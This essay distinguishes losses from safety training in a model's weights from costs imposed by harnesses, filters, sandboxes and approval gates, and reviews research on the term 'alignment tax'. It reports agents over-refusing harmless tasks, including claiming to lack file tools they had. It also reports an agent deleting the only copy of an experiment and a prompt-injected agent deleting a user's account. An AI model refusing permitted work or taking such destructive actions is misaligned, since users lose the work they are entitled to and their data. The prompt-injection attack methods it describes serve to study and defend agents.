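This works well when the model has become less reliable. Suppose the tuned model in the full harness has a 62% chance of completing any task, its attempts are independent, and a test shows whether each one worked. To get from 62 completed tasks out of 100 back to 70, it must complete 8 of the 38 it failed, which takes about 13 more attempts. The tax is therefore about 13%, not counting the compute used to run the tests. If the model failed those 8 tasks because it refused them, though, it would probably refuse them every time, and no amount of compute would recover the loss.

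More samples can't make a forbidden action succeed either. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When a task needs a download and the harness blocks the network, *p* is 0, so the chance stays at 0 for any *n*. By Leike's measure, the tax on a bounded product would be infinite even if it still completed 50 tasks out of 100. More compute also can't make up for the hours an agent spends waiting for somebody to approve a command.

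Leike's measure does apply to some architectural costs. GAAP, the plan-ahead harness, roughly matched an ordinary agent on AgentDojo at more than three times the price, which is a tax of more than 200% if price tracks compute. Extra attempts can therefore recover some losses from training and some from the harness, so a developer can't use Leike's measure to tell which of the two caused a loss.

### Settings or weights

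A developer can usually tell the two costs apart by checking whether changing the settings is enough to undo the loss or whether the weights must change. Settings include the prompt, tools, permissions, filters, and limits on time or steps. The developer takes a task that the safer system failed, loosens the settings without changing the weights, and runs the task again. If the system now succeeds, the loss was an architectural cost. If it succeeds only with different weights, the loss was an alignment tax, provided the developer had changed the weights for safety. In the invented example, changing the settings alone would recover 13 tasks, changing the weights alone would recover 1, and the other 7 would need both.

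Whoever runs this test needs the developer's level of access, since customers often can't change the settings that matter.

**A refusal learned in training.** A trained refusal usually persists when tools or permissions change, so it is the clearest case of an alignment tax. OpenAI has dealt with some of these refusals by changing the weights. According to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it fine-tuned a variant of GPT-5.4 to refuse legitimate security work less often and gave vetted professionals access to it.

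Prompts complicate this case. A model may refuse a question about drug doses from an anonymous user but answer it when the system prompt explains that the user is a nurse. Changing a setting then undoes the loss, but the model needed the explanation only because of its safety training. The experiment with four systems handles this better than the simple test. The tuned model scores lower than the untuned one with the bare prompt but matches it with the fuller prompt, so the alignment tax depends on the harness.

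**An output filter.** A filter is a separate program, usually a classifier, that blocks some of what the model receives or produces. Its performance cost is architectural because the developer can switch it off. Anthropic's newest large model allows an unusually clean measurement because its two versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, have identical weights. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has stricter safeguards on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, each with a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. The 5.1-point difference is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. It also comes from only 66 tasks, some of them in computational biology, where Fable's safeguards are more likely to block harmless work.

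Customers can't easily tell a filter from a trained refusal. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of a security request that can fail either because the system flags the chat or because the model declines and offers safer help. OpenAI offers vetted users a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer classifier refusals, which is a change of settings. It also offers a smaller group GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it trained to be more permissive.

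A safeguard can also act inside the model without changing its weights. Anthropic at first planned to make Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, less effective at some requests about developing frontier AI, without telling the user. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, the planned methods included altering the prompt and using steering vectors, which shift a model's internal representations while it runs. After strong criticism, Anthropic replaced these measures within 48 hours with a visible switch to an Opus model. Because steering leaves the weights unchanged, the lost performance would have been an architectural cost, although a user who saw only worse answers might reasonably have blamed the model's training. The switch to Opus is also a system setting, even though the answer then comes from different weights.

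**A system prompt that says "ask first".** If a developer adds a line telling the agent to ask before deleting anything, the agent will usually stop and wait. Deleting the line removes the wait, so the cost is architectural. The model could ignore the line, which would weaken the protection but not change where the cost comes from.

**A model trained to ask first.** The user sees the same pause when the developer has trained the model to ask. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes Operator, a web-browsing assistant that asked for confirmation before critical actions. A user can't tell whether such a request comes from the model's training, the system prompt or a rule in the code. If it comes from training, deleting a line from the system prompt may not stop it, and the time lost is an alignment tax.

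OpenAI has since moved much of this behaviour from the model's weights to its instructions. It had trained earlier models on a single policy about when to ask for confirmation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it trained GPT-5.4 to follow whatever confirmation policy appears in its instructions. OpenAI sets the policy for high-risk actions, and developers can write their own for the rest. OpenAI can now change its policy quickly, and developers can remove many of the pauses by editing text. The same pause could therefore be an alignment tax in an older model and an architectural cost in GPT-5.4. Training GPT-5.4 to follow such policies may also have reduced its abilities somewhat, and editing the policy would not restore them.

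### A model trained inside one vendor's harness

Companies increasingly train a model and its harness together. OpenAI says in *Using GPT-5.4* that it post-trained the model on specific tools, and in *Computer use* that it trained GPT-5.4 and later models to work well in a harness where the model writes and runs short scripts. Suppose a customer moves such a model into a restricted harness with different tools, and its performance falls. Moving it back would recover the whole loss, so the loss is architectural, but some of it may come from the unfamiliar tools rather than the restrictions.

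Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, measured how far a change of harness can make up for training in a different one. They trained small Qwen models on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores such as putting a clean knife in a drawer. Their harnesses ranged from one that gave the model a one-line description of each tool to one that gave full descriptions, listed the tools that would work at each step and reported what the agent was carrying.

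A 7-billion-parameter model trained in the sparse harness and tested in the richest one scored 22.5 points lower than the same model trained in the richest harness from the start. In another set of runs, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 67.6% after a late switch of this kind, 75.9% after a short period of extra training in the richest harness, and about 82% when trained there from the start. No setting could have closed the gap of about 14 points between the first and last of these scores, because the model had learned to work without the extra information.

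The loss is in the weights, but it isn't an alignment tax, because the researchers didn't choose the sparse harness for safety. It would be an alignment tax if a company trained an agent in a bounded harness to make it safer, then removed the limits, and the agent still did worse than one trained without them.

The tools' names and formats can also affect performance. Kim and colleagues renamed the game's 13 tools and merged them into 5, without changing what an agent could do. The 7-billion-parameter model trained in the sparse harness then scored 2.7%, compared with 13.5% for the same model before that training. A version trained with a different algorithm kept calling tools that didn't exist, such as "GoToLocation". Larger models may cope better with new tools, but an experiment that compares a full harness with a bounded one should still use the same tool names and formats in both. Otherwise,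 a loss caused by unfamiliar tools may be attributed to the restrictions. A developer who has to change the names or formats could add a fifth system by training the tuned model further in the bounded harness. Any loss that this training recovered would be due to the unfamiliar harness, and the remaining loss would be closer to the effect of the limits themselves.

Developers can also deliberately train the effect of a harness into a model's weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this harness distillation. A specialised harness guides the model during training, and the developer then discards the harness and keeps the improved behaviour. However, models trained on runs from a richer harness may later call tools they no longer have and use up their turns, and in one test this kind of training left the score unchanged at 12%. In principle, a developer could do the same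 with a safety gate by training a model until it stopped attempting the actions that the gate blocks, and then removing the gate. Users would lose the same tasks as before, but the loss would now be an alignment tax instead of an architectural cost.

### What outsiders can measure

An outside researcher with paid access to a frontier model can build a full harness and a bounded one and test the tuned model in both. In the invented example, the scores would be 62 and 49, for an architectural cost of 13. Measuring the other losses, including the total and the interaction, requires the untuned model. The provider's own filters, which the researcher can't switch off, might lower even the score of 62.

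Anthropic creates such a version during training, and selected outside evaluators test models with harmlessness training, without it, or both. But the capability scores in Anthropic's system card come from Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same safety training. Comparing them shows how much the filters reduce performance, but not the size of the alignment tax.

OpenAI's permissive models are imperfect substitutes for an untuned version. The GPT-5.4 variant has new abilities and also refuses less, so a higher score would not show the effect of refusal training alone. GPT-5.5-Cyber is a closer substitute, because OpenAI trained it mainly to be more permissive and didn't intend a significant increase in ability. But it is more permissive only about security, and few researchers can access it.

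Outsiders can use versions of open models that other people have altered to refuse less. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) pairs official models with such versions in one fixed harness and adds ordinary coding tasks as a control. The alteration may damage other abilities or remove only some of the safety training, so the altered version is not the same as the model before that training. The coding tasks help reveal damage to other abilities. If the altered version also does worse on them, its score on the security tasks probably understates what a model without safety training could do.

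## Why the two costs are confused

People confuse the two costs partly because few outsiders can run the experiment that separates them, and partly because "alignment tax" has been used for both. Safety researchers first used the term for all the costs of aligned AI. Machine learning researchers later used it for a drop in test scores after fine-tuning, and both uses are still current.

### From development time to a tax

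The idea predates the name. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) compared a careful project with one that cuts every corner, assuming both have the same ideas and similar computing power. He expected the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. He argued mainly from ordinary engineering, writing that most of the cost of a rocket goes to keeping it from exploding.

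Yudkowsky's list of delays, on the website Arbital, includes work on the AI itself, such as giving it the right values and building parts that people can inspect. It also includes limits on how the project runs the AI. For example, the careful project can't use Amazon's cloud servers, because it doesn't trust Amazon with the code and wants to keep the AI away from the internet. People also review every major event, so the work can go no faster than their reviews. The list therefore includes earlier versions of both costs compared here, although Yudkowsky measured them in development time rather than lost performance.

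According to Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax*, the first recorded use of the term is in a talk that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave at the EA Global conference in San Francisco on 29 August 2019. Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea, described a possible tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent. He defined the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The cost he was discussing was lost competence, and his definition covers that loss whether it comes from training the model or from limiting what it may do.

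Christiano had little need to separate the two costs, because a developer's willingness to pay the alignment tax depends on its total size. According to the EA Forum wiki, he thinks people can either pay the tax, by persuading developers to accept it or helping them coordinate, or reduce it, by making AI algorithms easier to align. LessWrong also treats the tax as a total. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, and with the maximum tax, an aligned system is useless.

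### One behaviour, from a prompt and from training

Anthropic quantified the idea two years later, using a method that had little in common with today's safety training. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote a prompt of about 4,600 words containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. They compared each model's scores on ordinary tasks with and without the prompt placed before the task.

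On two Python coding tests, the prompt made small models noticeably worse and the two largest models, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it lowered performance slightly, by an amount that didn't depend much on model size. Askell and colleagues concluded that the alignment tax, or loss of performance, was small for large models, and warned that stronger interventions might reduce performance more. The weights were the same with and without the prompt, so any loss in this comparison came from the text that the harness supplied.

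A long prompt takes up room in the model's context and uses extra compute. To avoid that, Askell and colleagues trained the behaviour into the weights by a method they called context distillation. If *C* is the prompt, *X* is any other text, *p*₀ is the original model and *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the copy being trained, the training minimises

*D*<sub>KL</sub>( *p*₀(*X* | *C*) ‖ *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*X*) ),

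a measure of how far the copy's predictions without the prompt are from the original's predictions with it. The distilled model also lost a little on Lambada. Human raters preferred the prompted version in about 53% of comparisons, which is weak evidence that distillation made the answers slightly worse.

Askell and colleagues called both losses an alignment tax, and they had no reason to separate them in their experiment. But a developer could undo the loss from the prompt by deleting it, while undoing the loss from training would require changing the weights again.

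### Leike's three taxes and the DALL·E 2 example

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which LessWrong linked to in January 2023, Leike kept the broad sense of "alignment tax" but divided it into three kinds, based on what the developer gives up. A performance tax is the performance lost compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the money and effort spent on alignment, including researchers' time and payments for human feedback. Leike guessed that InstructGPT had cost 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to make a pretrained model aligned enough to release. This took about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could do the same work in about three.

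The division is useful for budgeting, but a performance tax can come from either the weights or the harness. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with more conservative safety measures than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Those measures made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Leike counted this as a performance tax "because the model effectively performed worse on some use cases". He noted that the competitors were more widely adopted, but also that the products differed in other ways.

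Leike doesn't say where the restrictions were. If OpenAI had removed certain pictures from the training data, the model itself would have been unable to draw some things. If a filter had rejected certain words in a request, the same model would have drawn the picture with the filter off. A designer would have seen the request fail in either case, even though the first loss is in the model's weights and the second is in the system around it.

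Leike also wrote that researchers had so far measured the performance tax by how much a model's score on standard benchmarks fell after fine-tuning. That method could detect only performance lost by changing the model, although his definition of the tax was broad enough to include performance lost by restricting the product.

### How the measurement became the meaning

Benchmark losses are easier to track than the hours users spend waiting for permission prompts, which probably helps explain why papers came to use the term mostly for benchmark losses. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI doubled the length of RLHF training for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and plotted its scores during training. On two reading tests, the model started above GPT-3 and ended slightly below it.

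*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that the tax grew as a model earned more reward from human preferences. The paper's most efficient remedy was to average the model's weights from before and after RLHF, which only makes sense for a loss that is in the weights.

More recent definitions leave the harness out altogether. Sun and colleagues write the tax as

Δ<sub>tax</sub> = Φ(θ<sub>pre</sub>) − Φ(θ<sub>safe</sub>),

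where Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ<sub>pre</sub> is the pretrained weights and θ<sub>safe</sub> is the weights after safety training. They count external guards, which screen a model's answers while it runs, as a form of safety alignment, and remark that these add delay and complexity. But a guard changes neither θ, so its cost never enters the formula.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats "safety tax" and "alignment tax" as the same thing and defines it as the general performance that fine-tuning on safety data will "inevitably sacrifice". That makes the loss certain by definition, although Anthropic had reported gains from RLHF in its larger models. LessWrong also gives "safety tax" as another name for the alignment tax but uses both in the broad sense, so the same two terms have different meanings on the forum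 and in the papers.

Later papers also cite Askell and colleagues (2021) for things they did not measure. *CheXalign* (2024), which applies preference training to models that interpret chest X-rays, cites them for losses after RLHF, but they measured a prompt and its distilled copy. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) cites them for the "technical, financial, and procedural burdens" of building AI that follows the law. It adds that if such systems lowered their owners' legal liability, the tax would become an "alignment subsidy". A lower risk of lawsuits is a real benefit to a buyer, but no language model benchmark would measure it.

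Researchers who agree that the tax comes from training still disagree about what it includes. Sun and colleagues attribute much of it to catastrophic forgetting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* counts a loss as an alignment tax if a careful prompt or a few worked examples bring the ability back, and as forgetting if the ability has gone completely. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), the tax is a "generalization gap", the loss on tasks outside the subject of the fine-tuning, which could also happen in a model trained for something unrelated to safety. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) uses the term for how training a model towards one value shifts its other values, rather than for a loss of ability.

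*Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, a 2022 forum post, presents a more basic objection to the narrow use. An imagined sceptic says that RLHF provides no safety worth mentioning, and none that would last in much more capable models, so calling its side effects an alignment tax is a "category error". The writer thinks this is a fair point but keeps the term because something is happening to these models and it needs a name. I think the sceptic's point is stronger as a warning about forecasts, because a small loss from teaching a chatbot to be polite is weak evidence of how much performance would be lost in making a much more powerful system safe.

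### The vocabulary of competitiveness

Safety researchers had developed a second way of talking about these costs before the papers narrowed the first. They called an aligned AI competitive if people who could build an unaligned one would still choose the aligned one. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) divided competitiveness into performance (how well and how fast a system does relevant tasks), cost (of building or operating it) and date (how soon someone can build it).

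Two months later, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) used two categories. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could carry out the training procedure without losing its lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the "final product" could do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do.

Applied to a coding assistant, these vocabularies and the two senses of the tax sort the costs as follows.

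| | Lower scores after refusal training | Waiting for approvals | Paying human raters | Months of delay before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | Performance tax | Performance tax | Development tax | Time-to-deployment tax |
| Kokotajlo | Performance | Performance | Cost | Date |
| Hubinger | Performance | Performance | Training | Training |
| Sun and colleagues | Alignment tax | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

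Leike, Kokotajlo and Hubinger all group refusal training with approval gates. Hubinger uses "training competitiveness" to mean the expense of carrying out training, although the term sounds as if it should cover the performance losses that training causes. If cheap training badly damaged a model's reasoning, the model would be training competitive but not performance competitive.

They were comparing whole approaches to building AI, so it was reasonable to look at the end result. But a developer can't use their categories to decide whether to change the weights or the settings.

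### One finished product

Ordinary users have even less information for telling the two costs apart. Companies often name the product after the model, so people say that "Claude" refused or "GPT" got worse when a filter or a permission rule may have been responsible. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes safeguards that developers have added at several layers of the technology, of which training is only one. Users see the combined effect of these safeguards.

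Benchmarks don't remove the difficulty of telling the two costs apart. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies of evaluation and safety and cautions that high scores are "not self-interpreting", since contamination, prompts and other details of the test affect what conclusions a score supports. The harness also affects this, but people usually talk about an agent's score as if it were the model's.

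People can also mistake evidence about training for evidence about restrictions. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Leike cites this as evidence that alignment had made models more usable, but adds that the figure ignores content restrictions and other safety measures, which might have costs of their own. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that aligned products have no performance cost, because it describes a model without the product's restrictions.

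### Two faulty inferences

With one word for both costs, it is easy to carry evidence about one of them over to the other. Suppose a manager reads that Anthropic's larger models did better after RLHF, and reasons about a new approval system like this:

1. Safety training costs little performance.
2. Restricting an AI's autonomy is a safety measure.
3. Therefore, restricting its autonomy costs little performance.

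The first premise is true of some models but not others, and the second is true. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because the evidence in the first premise covers only safety training, which is just one kind of safety measure.

The manager's conclusion requires a stronger first premise, that safety measures in general reduce performance only slightly, and that premise is false. ClawGuard's agents lost more than a fifth of their normal performance on browser tasks when nobody answered the approval requests. The change of premise is easy to miss because "alignment tax" can mean either the loss from training or every performance loss from safety measures. "The alignment tax is small" may be true in the first sense, but "Restricted autonomy is part of the alignment tax" is true only in the second, where the tax is not small.

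The conclusion might happen to be right for a particular product. Sohail and Haider's restricted assistant completed more tasks than the unrestricted one. But they learned this by testing the restrictions, and they could not have learned it from any result about RLHF.

The other inference runs from the harness to the model:

1. Bounded systems do worse than unrestricted ones on long tasks.
2. A bounded system is an aligned model.
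3. Therefore, aligning models is expensive.

The first premise is plausible, since GAAP did worse than an ordinary agent on the less predictable tasks. The evidence on very long jobs is weaker, but the argument would fail even if that evidence were overwhelming.

The second premise is wrong. A developer can put a raw pretrained model, with no safety training, in a sandbox without network access, or let a carefully trained model run for days with full permissions. Whether a system is bounded therefore depends on the harness. The first premise does imply that bounding a system reduces its performance on long tasks, which is a reasonable concern but a different claim.

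A company that confuses the two costs may underestimate how much restrictions reduce performance, and adopt approval gates without allowing for the work it will lose. It may also overestimate the effect of safety training and skip training that would have reduced performance by almost nothing.

### The case for one broad term

Some people think the distinction isn't worth the trouble. In the comments on *Three kinds of competitiveness*, one person prefers a single measure, "competitive with X% overhead", because a developer can usually trade performance against cost. Another thinks it is fine to say "competitiveness" and be more specific only when necessary.

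Leike's account of the market supports them. If two companies sell similar models and one performs worse at a task because of its safety measures, customers who care about that task will tend to leave. He thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive because customers can easily switch providers. In the invented example with four systems, the safer product completes 49 tasks and its unrestricted rival completes 70. Those two numbers are all that a buyer choosing between the products needs. They are also enough for the rival company and for anyone forecasting whether safe products will survive in the market, which is close to what Christiano was asking in 2019.

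The reply holds when someone has to accept or reject a whole product and knows its total performance cost, but not when they can change part of the product, as many customers can. If the company selling the safer product lets a customer loosen the sandbox, the product can again do 13 of the 21 missing tasks. If training had caused all 21 losses, the customer's only option would be to buy something else.

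The total can also mean different things to different buyers. A commenter replying in the same discussion points out that X will vary enormously with the kind of competition. Doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter in a gradual economic contest, but as much as cutting it to a hundredth for advisers in a struggle between rival powers.

Leike makes a similar point about using AI to do alignment research. Suppose the computing for that research would cost 1% as much as developing the next AI system. A 1,000% tax would raise this to only 11%, which a developer might well accept, although a tax of that size would ruin a commercial product. Delay would matter much more, because alignment research has to keep up with progress in capabilities.

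A total also doesn't carry over from one product to the next. A company that knows its chatbot loses 5% to safety measures can't assume that a coding agent built on the same model will lose 5%. The agent will keep the refusals trained into the model, but the company will choose new tools, permissions and time limits for it.

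## How the two costs affect each other

An agent may have to get dozens of steps right in a row, so safety training that slightly lowers the quality of each answer can make it fail at a long task. Restricting the system can hide that loss, because a system that takes only a few steps has fewer chances to go wrong. The amount of restriction also changes how much safety training a developer needs, and vice versa. A restricted system also produces less experience for training later models.

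### A small loss at every step

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and safety training lowers this to 97%. On a one-step task, the alignment tax is 2 percentage points. On a 50-step task, the original model succeeds with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, and the safety-trained model with probability 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%, so the tax is 39 points. A developer who tested both models in a harness limited to one step would conclude that the training had barely reduced performance.

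This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the agent never fixes its mistakes. If it fixes some, the tax on the 50-step task shrinks.

| Share of mistakes repaired | Original model | Tuned model | Alignment tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 22% | 39 points |
| Half | 78% | 47% | 31 points |
| Nine in ten | 95% | 86% | 9 points |

A harness that hides test results and error messages adds an architectural cost, and it can also increase the alignment tax because the agent is less able to fix its mistakes.

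Real agents often fail to recover from their mistakes. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), Rahman, Kim and colleagues studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After its first mistake, an agent solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake. A step that followed a wrong step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong as one that followed a correct step. Part of that difference is probably because hard tasks produce many wrong steps, whether or not one causes the next. Software agents recovered more often than computer-use agents because their environment gave them better feedback.

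Multiplying success rates across steps can also exaggerate the loss. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked requests to online services. Multiplying the models' success rates on the separate subtasks predicted that they would complete 41.4% of the longest chains, but they completed 74.4%, leaving out chains that no model could solve. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which doesn't check every earlier subtask in a chain. The rest probably arises because a model that succeeds on the early parts of a chain tends to succeed on the later ones.

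Researchers also disagree about whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that it might. If it does, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. In 2026, Ord concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao replies in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that curves of success against task length can't show this. If the risk is constant within each task but higher in some tasks than in others, low-risk tasks make up more of the successes at longer lengths, so the average risk appears to fall. Zhao's analysis of repeated runs suggests that the risk may rise for some frontier models, but it depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. The 39-point loss is therefore best read as an illustration of how a loop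 can magnify a performance cost, not as a forecast.

### The Autonomy Tax experiment

In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) measured how safety training against prompt injection affects agents that work in a loop. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that the agent reads. They tested three versions of the training. StruQ fine-tunes a model on text in which markers separate instructions from outside data. SecAlign uses DPO to make a model prefer safe answers to attacks. Meta SecAlign is Meta's DPO-trained version, which has a special label for untrusted data.

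Each agent attempted 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks involving office files, Slack messages, banking and travel, with a limit of ten steps. To see whether suspicious wording alone would disrupt the agents, the researchers added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool results. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Model and training | Failed at the first step | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
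| Llama-3-8B, original | 3.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, StruQ | 77.3% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, SecAlign | 47.4% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta SecAlign | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 2.1% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B, StruQ | 76.3% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B, SecAlign | 46.4% | 1.0% |

The paper reports first-step failure rates of 47% to 77% for defended models, against 3% for the originals. At the first step an agent had seen only its instructions and the task, so it could not have been reacting to a suspicious document. The StruQ models mostly produced actions that the harness could not read, while the SecAlign models mostly refused. When asked to find a quarterly report in a folder, Llama with SecAlign replied that it could not work with files, although its prompt listed the file tools.

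The harness then made things worse by treating each refusal as a temporary error and querying the model again. The model kept refusing until it ran out of steps. In one banking task, Mistral with SecAlign checked the balance correctly and then declined to continue nine times.

Running the model in a loop can also make up for damage from training. Llama with StruQ made a valid first move in only 22.7% of its tasks but completed only 6.2 percentage points fewer tasks than the original model. It is puzzling, though, that it finished 41.2% of its tasks within two steps after so few valid first moves.

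Li and Zhao attribute the failures to shortcut learning, in which a model picks up a surface pattern that happens to separate the training examples. Attacks often contain words such as "ignore" and "override", so a model can learn to distrust those words without learning to recognise an attack. On 61 harmless technical texts, Llama with StruQ refused 70.5%, while the original Llama refused none. Shortcut learning explains the refusals better than StruQ's unreadable actions, which could also come from the forgetting that ordinary fine-tuning causes.

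The paper also reports that defence training made the models worse at catching attacks. Llama's detection rate fell from 82.7% to 26.7% with SecAlign. However, the researchers chose 160 of the 289 test attacks because an original model had refused them and a defended one had not, so the fall may not be typical.

The headline comparison is also misleading because it uses two different base models. The paper compares a defended Mistral model, which timed out on 99% of tasks, with a baseline Llama model, which timed out on 13%. Mistral timed out on 49.5% of tasks before any defence training. Completion and timeout rates also add up to 100% for every model, so the completion rate may count every run that ended before the limit, including those with wrong answers.

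Meta SecAlign lost only 1 point, and even that figure comes from comparing a model built on Llama-3.1 with a Llama-3 baseline. When the researchers used Meta's label for untrusted data, the model completed 89.7% of tasks, slightly more than the baseline. Li and Zhao conclude that defence training "systematically destroys agent competence", but in their results two of the three methods did so, to very different degrees, on small models.

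No independent replication seems to have appeared. The closest thing to a reply is *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), in which Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues at Microsoft Research trained three small models to plan, check for safety, and then act or refuse. During training, they compared whole runs rather than single answers. The trained models refused more injection attacks, and their performance on harmless tasks held steady or improved. The two studies used different models and tests, so they don't directly contradict each other, but together they suggest that the loss depends on whether training teaches a model to act as well as to refuse.

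### Trading one safeguard for the other

A developer who has trained a model to be more trustworthy may be able to remove some gates, such as human approval of commands. Suppose one command in 500 would do damage that takes 1,000 minutes to repair, and a human reviewer catches half of the bad ones. Each review then saves one minute of repair on average, so it is worthwhile if it takes half a minute. If training reduces the bad commands to one in 5,000, each review saves only a tenth of a minute, which is less time than it takes.

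Restricting the system also reduces the benefit of further safety training. If a sandbox limits the same damage to 100 minutes, the expected harm per command falls from 2 minutes to 0.2. In the invented example with four systems, a company that could safely drop the sandbox would recover 13 tasks, while one that dropped the training would recover only 1.

How far a harness can substitute for training may depend on the model. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking conduct rules in five harnesses. One Qwen model followed the rules in 93.6% of cases when the harness included a reviewer, but in only 82.1% when the model had to search for the policy. For one DeepSeek model, the harness made no detectable difference. The evidence that the effect differs between models is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

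Li and Zhao go furthest towards replacing training with restrictions. Their follow-up paper, *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), calls the idea of an alignment tax for agents a category error. A model can learn to recognise harmful text because it is harmful whoever reads it, but the harm in deleting an account depends on whether the user authorised the deletion, which the model may have no way of knowing. They propose giving an agent only the permissions its task requires (least privilege) and having a program outside the model check each action against those permissions. Developers could then drop the defence training and keep the ability it would have removed.

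*Bounded Agents* (2026) gives some support to this approach. On AgentDojo, its external checks stopped every attack, as did those of an earlier system, Progent. With the new checks, the agent completed 58.8% of the banking tasks and 86.7% of the office tasks while under attack, about the same as with Progent. But developers have to write classifiers and restrictions for each domain, and these would be much harder to specify for open-ended work, which Li and Zhao list as an unsolved problem.

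Their own example also weakens the case for dropping training. An attacker asks an agent to delete a user's account as part of "QA testing". The original Llama refused, saying it could not confirm that anyone had authorised this, while the version trained with StruQ deleted the account. The original's caution presumably came from its ordinary post-training, which means that weights can hold at least some useful judgement about actions. The example shows only that StruQ, one method of adding more, failed.

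Each safeguard catches some of the other's failures, which is the argument for keeping both. Suppose a trained model attempts 5% of the harmful actions that attackers ask for, and a gate misses 10% of the attempts. If the failures are independent, 0.5% of the requested actions get through. Without the gate, 5% would get through, and without the training, 10% would. But if the same requests get past both the model and the gate, the combined rate could be as high as 5%, and the gate would add delay but no protection. A classifier built on a similar language model is more likely than a sandbox with no network connection to fail on the same requests as the model.

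Restrictions and training also deal with different harms. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. A rule that protected the folder would have prevented the loss however the model behaved, but a sandbox that let the agent write to that folder would not have. When harm is this hard to undo, the repair-time calculation no longer works, and a developer has a good reason to accept the performance loss from both safeguards.

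### Practice that a restricted system never gets

Developers train agents on records of agents at work. *OpenForgeRL* (2026), by Yu, Peng and colleagues, describes a program that sits between the harness and the model, records each prompt and response, and turns finished runs into training data. If the harness allows only one answer, or stops the agent after three steps, the records contain no examples of an agent discovering at step 30 that it went wrong at step 12.

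*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* gives some idea of how useful such records are for training. It compares agents trained on portions of a stronger model's runs, at four different lengths. Across 36 tasks, agents trained on the shortest portions had 27 successful runs in which they noticed and fixed an error they had made, while those trained on the longest had 42. On five tasks examined more fully, the pass rate rose from 50% to 80%, although agents trained on the second-longest portions did worse than those trained on the second-shortest.

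Restricting a product doesn't have to restrict training, because a developer can let a model work freely in an isolated test environment and sell it in a harness that limits what it can do. The next model gets less practice if the developer relies on customers' runs for realistic tasks, or also bars models from using tools during training.

An ordinary comparison of harnesses can miss this loss. If a company has trained its model only on short, supervised runs, the model may do little better when someone removes the limits for a test, because it never learned to work without supervision. The measured architectural cost would then be small. To measure the whole loss, the company would need to train a second model on long runs, which is far more expensive than changing a setting.

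Long runs in a single harness don't entirely solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that a model can come to depend on the harness it trained in. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), such a model may produce unreadable tool calls when the format changes, behave worse when the harness arranges its history differently, or fail to plan when the harness stops prompting it to reflect. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's open model, describes training in many small harnesses with different prompts, tools and ways of managing context.

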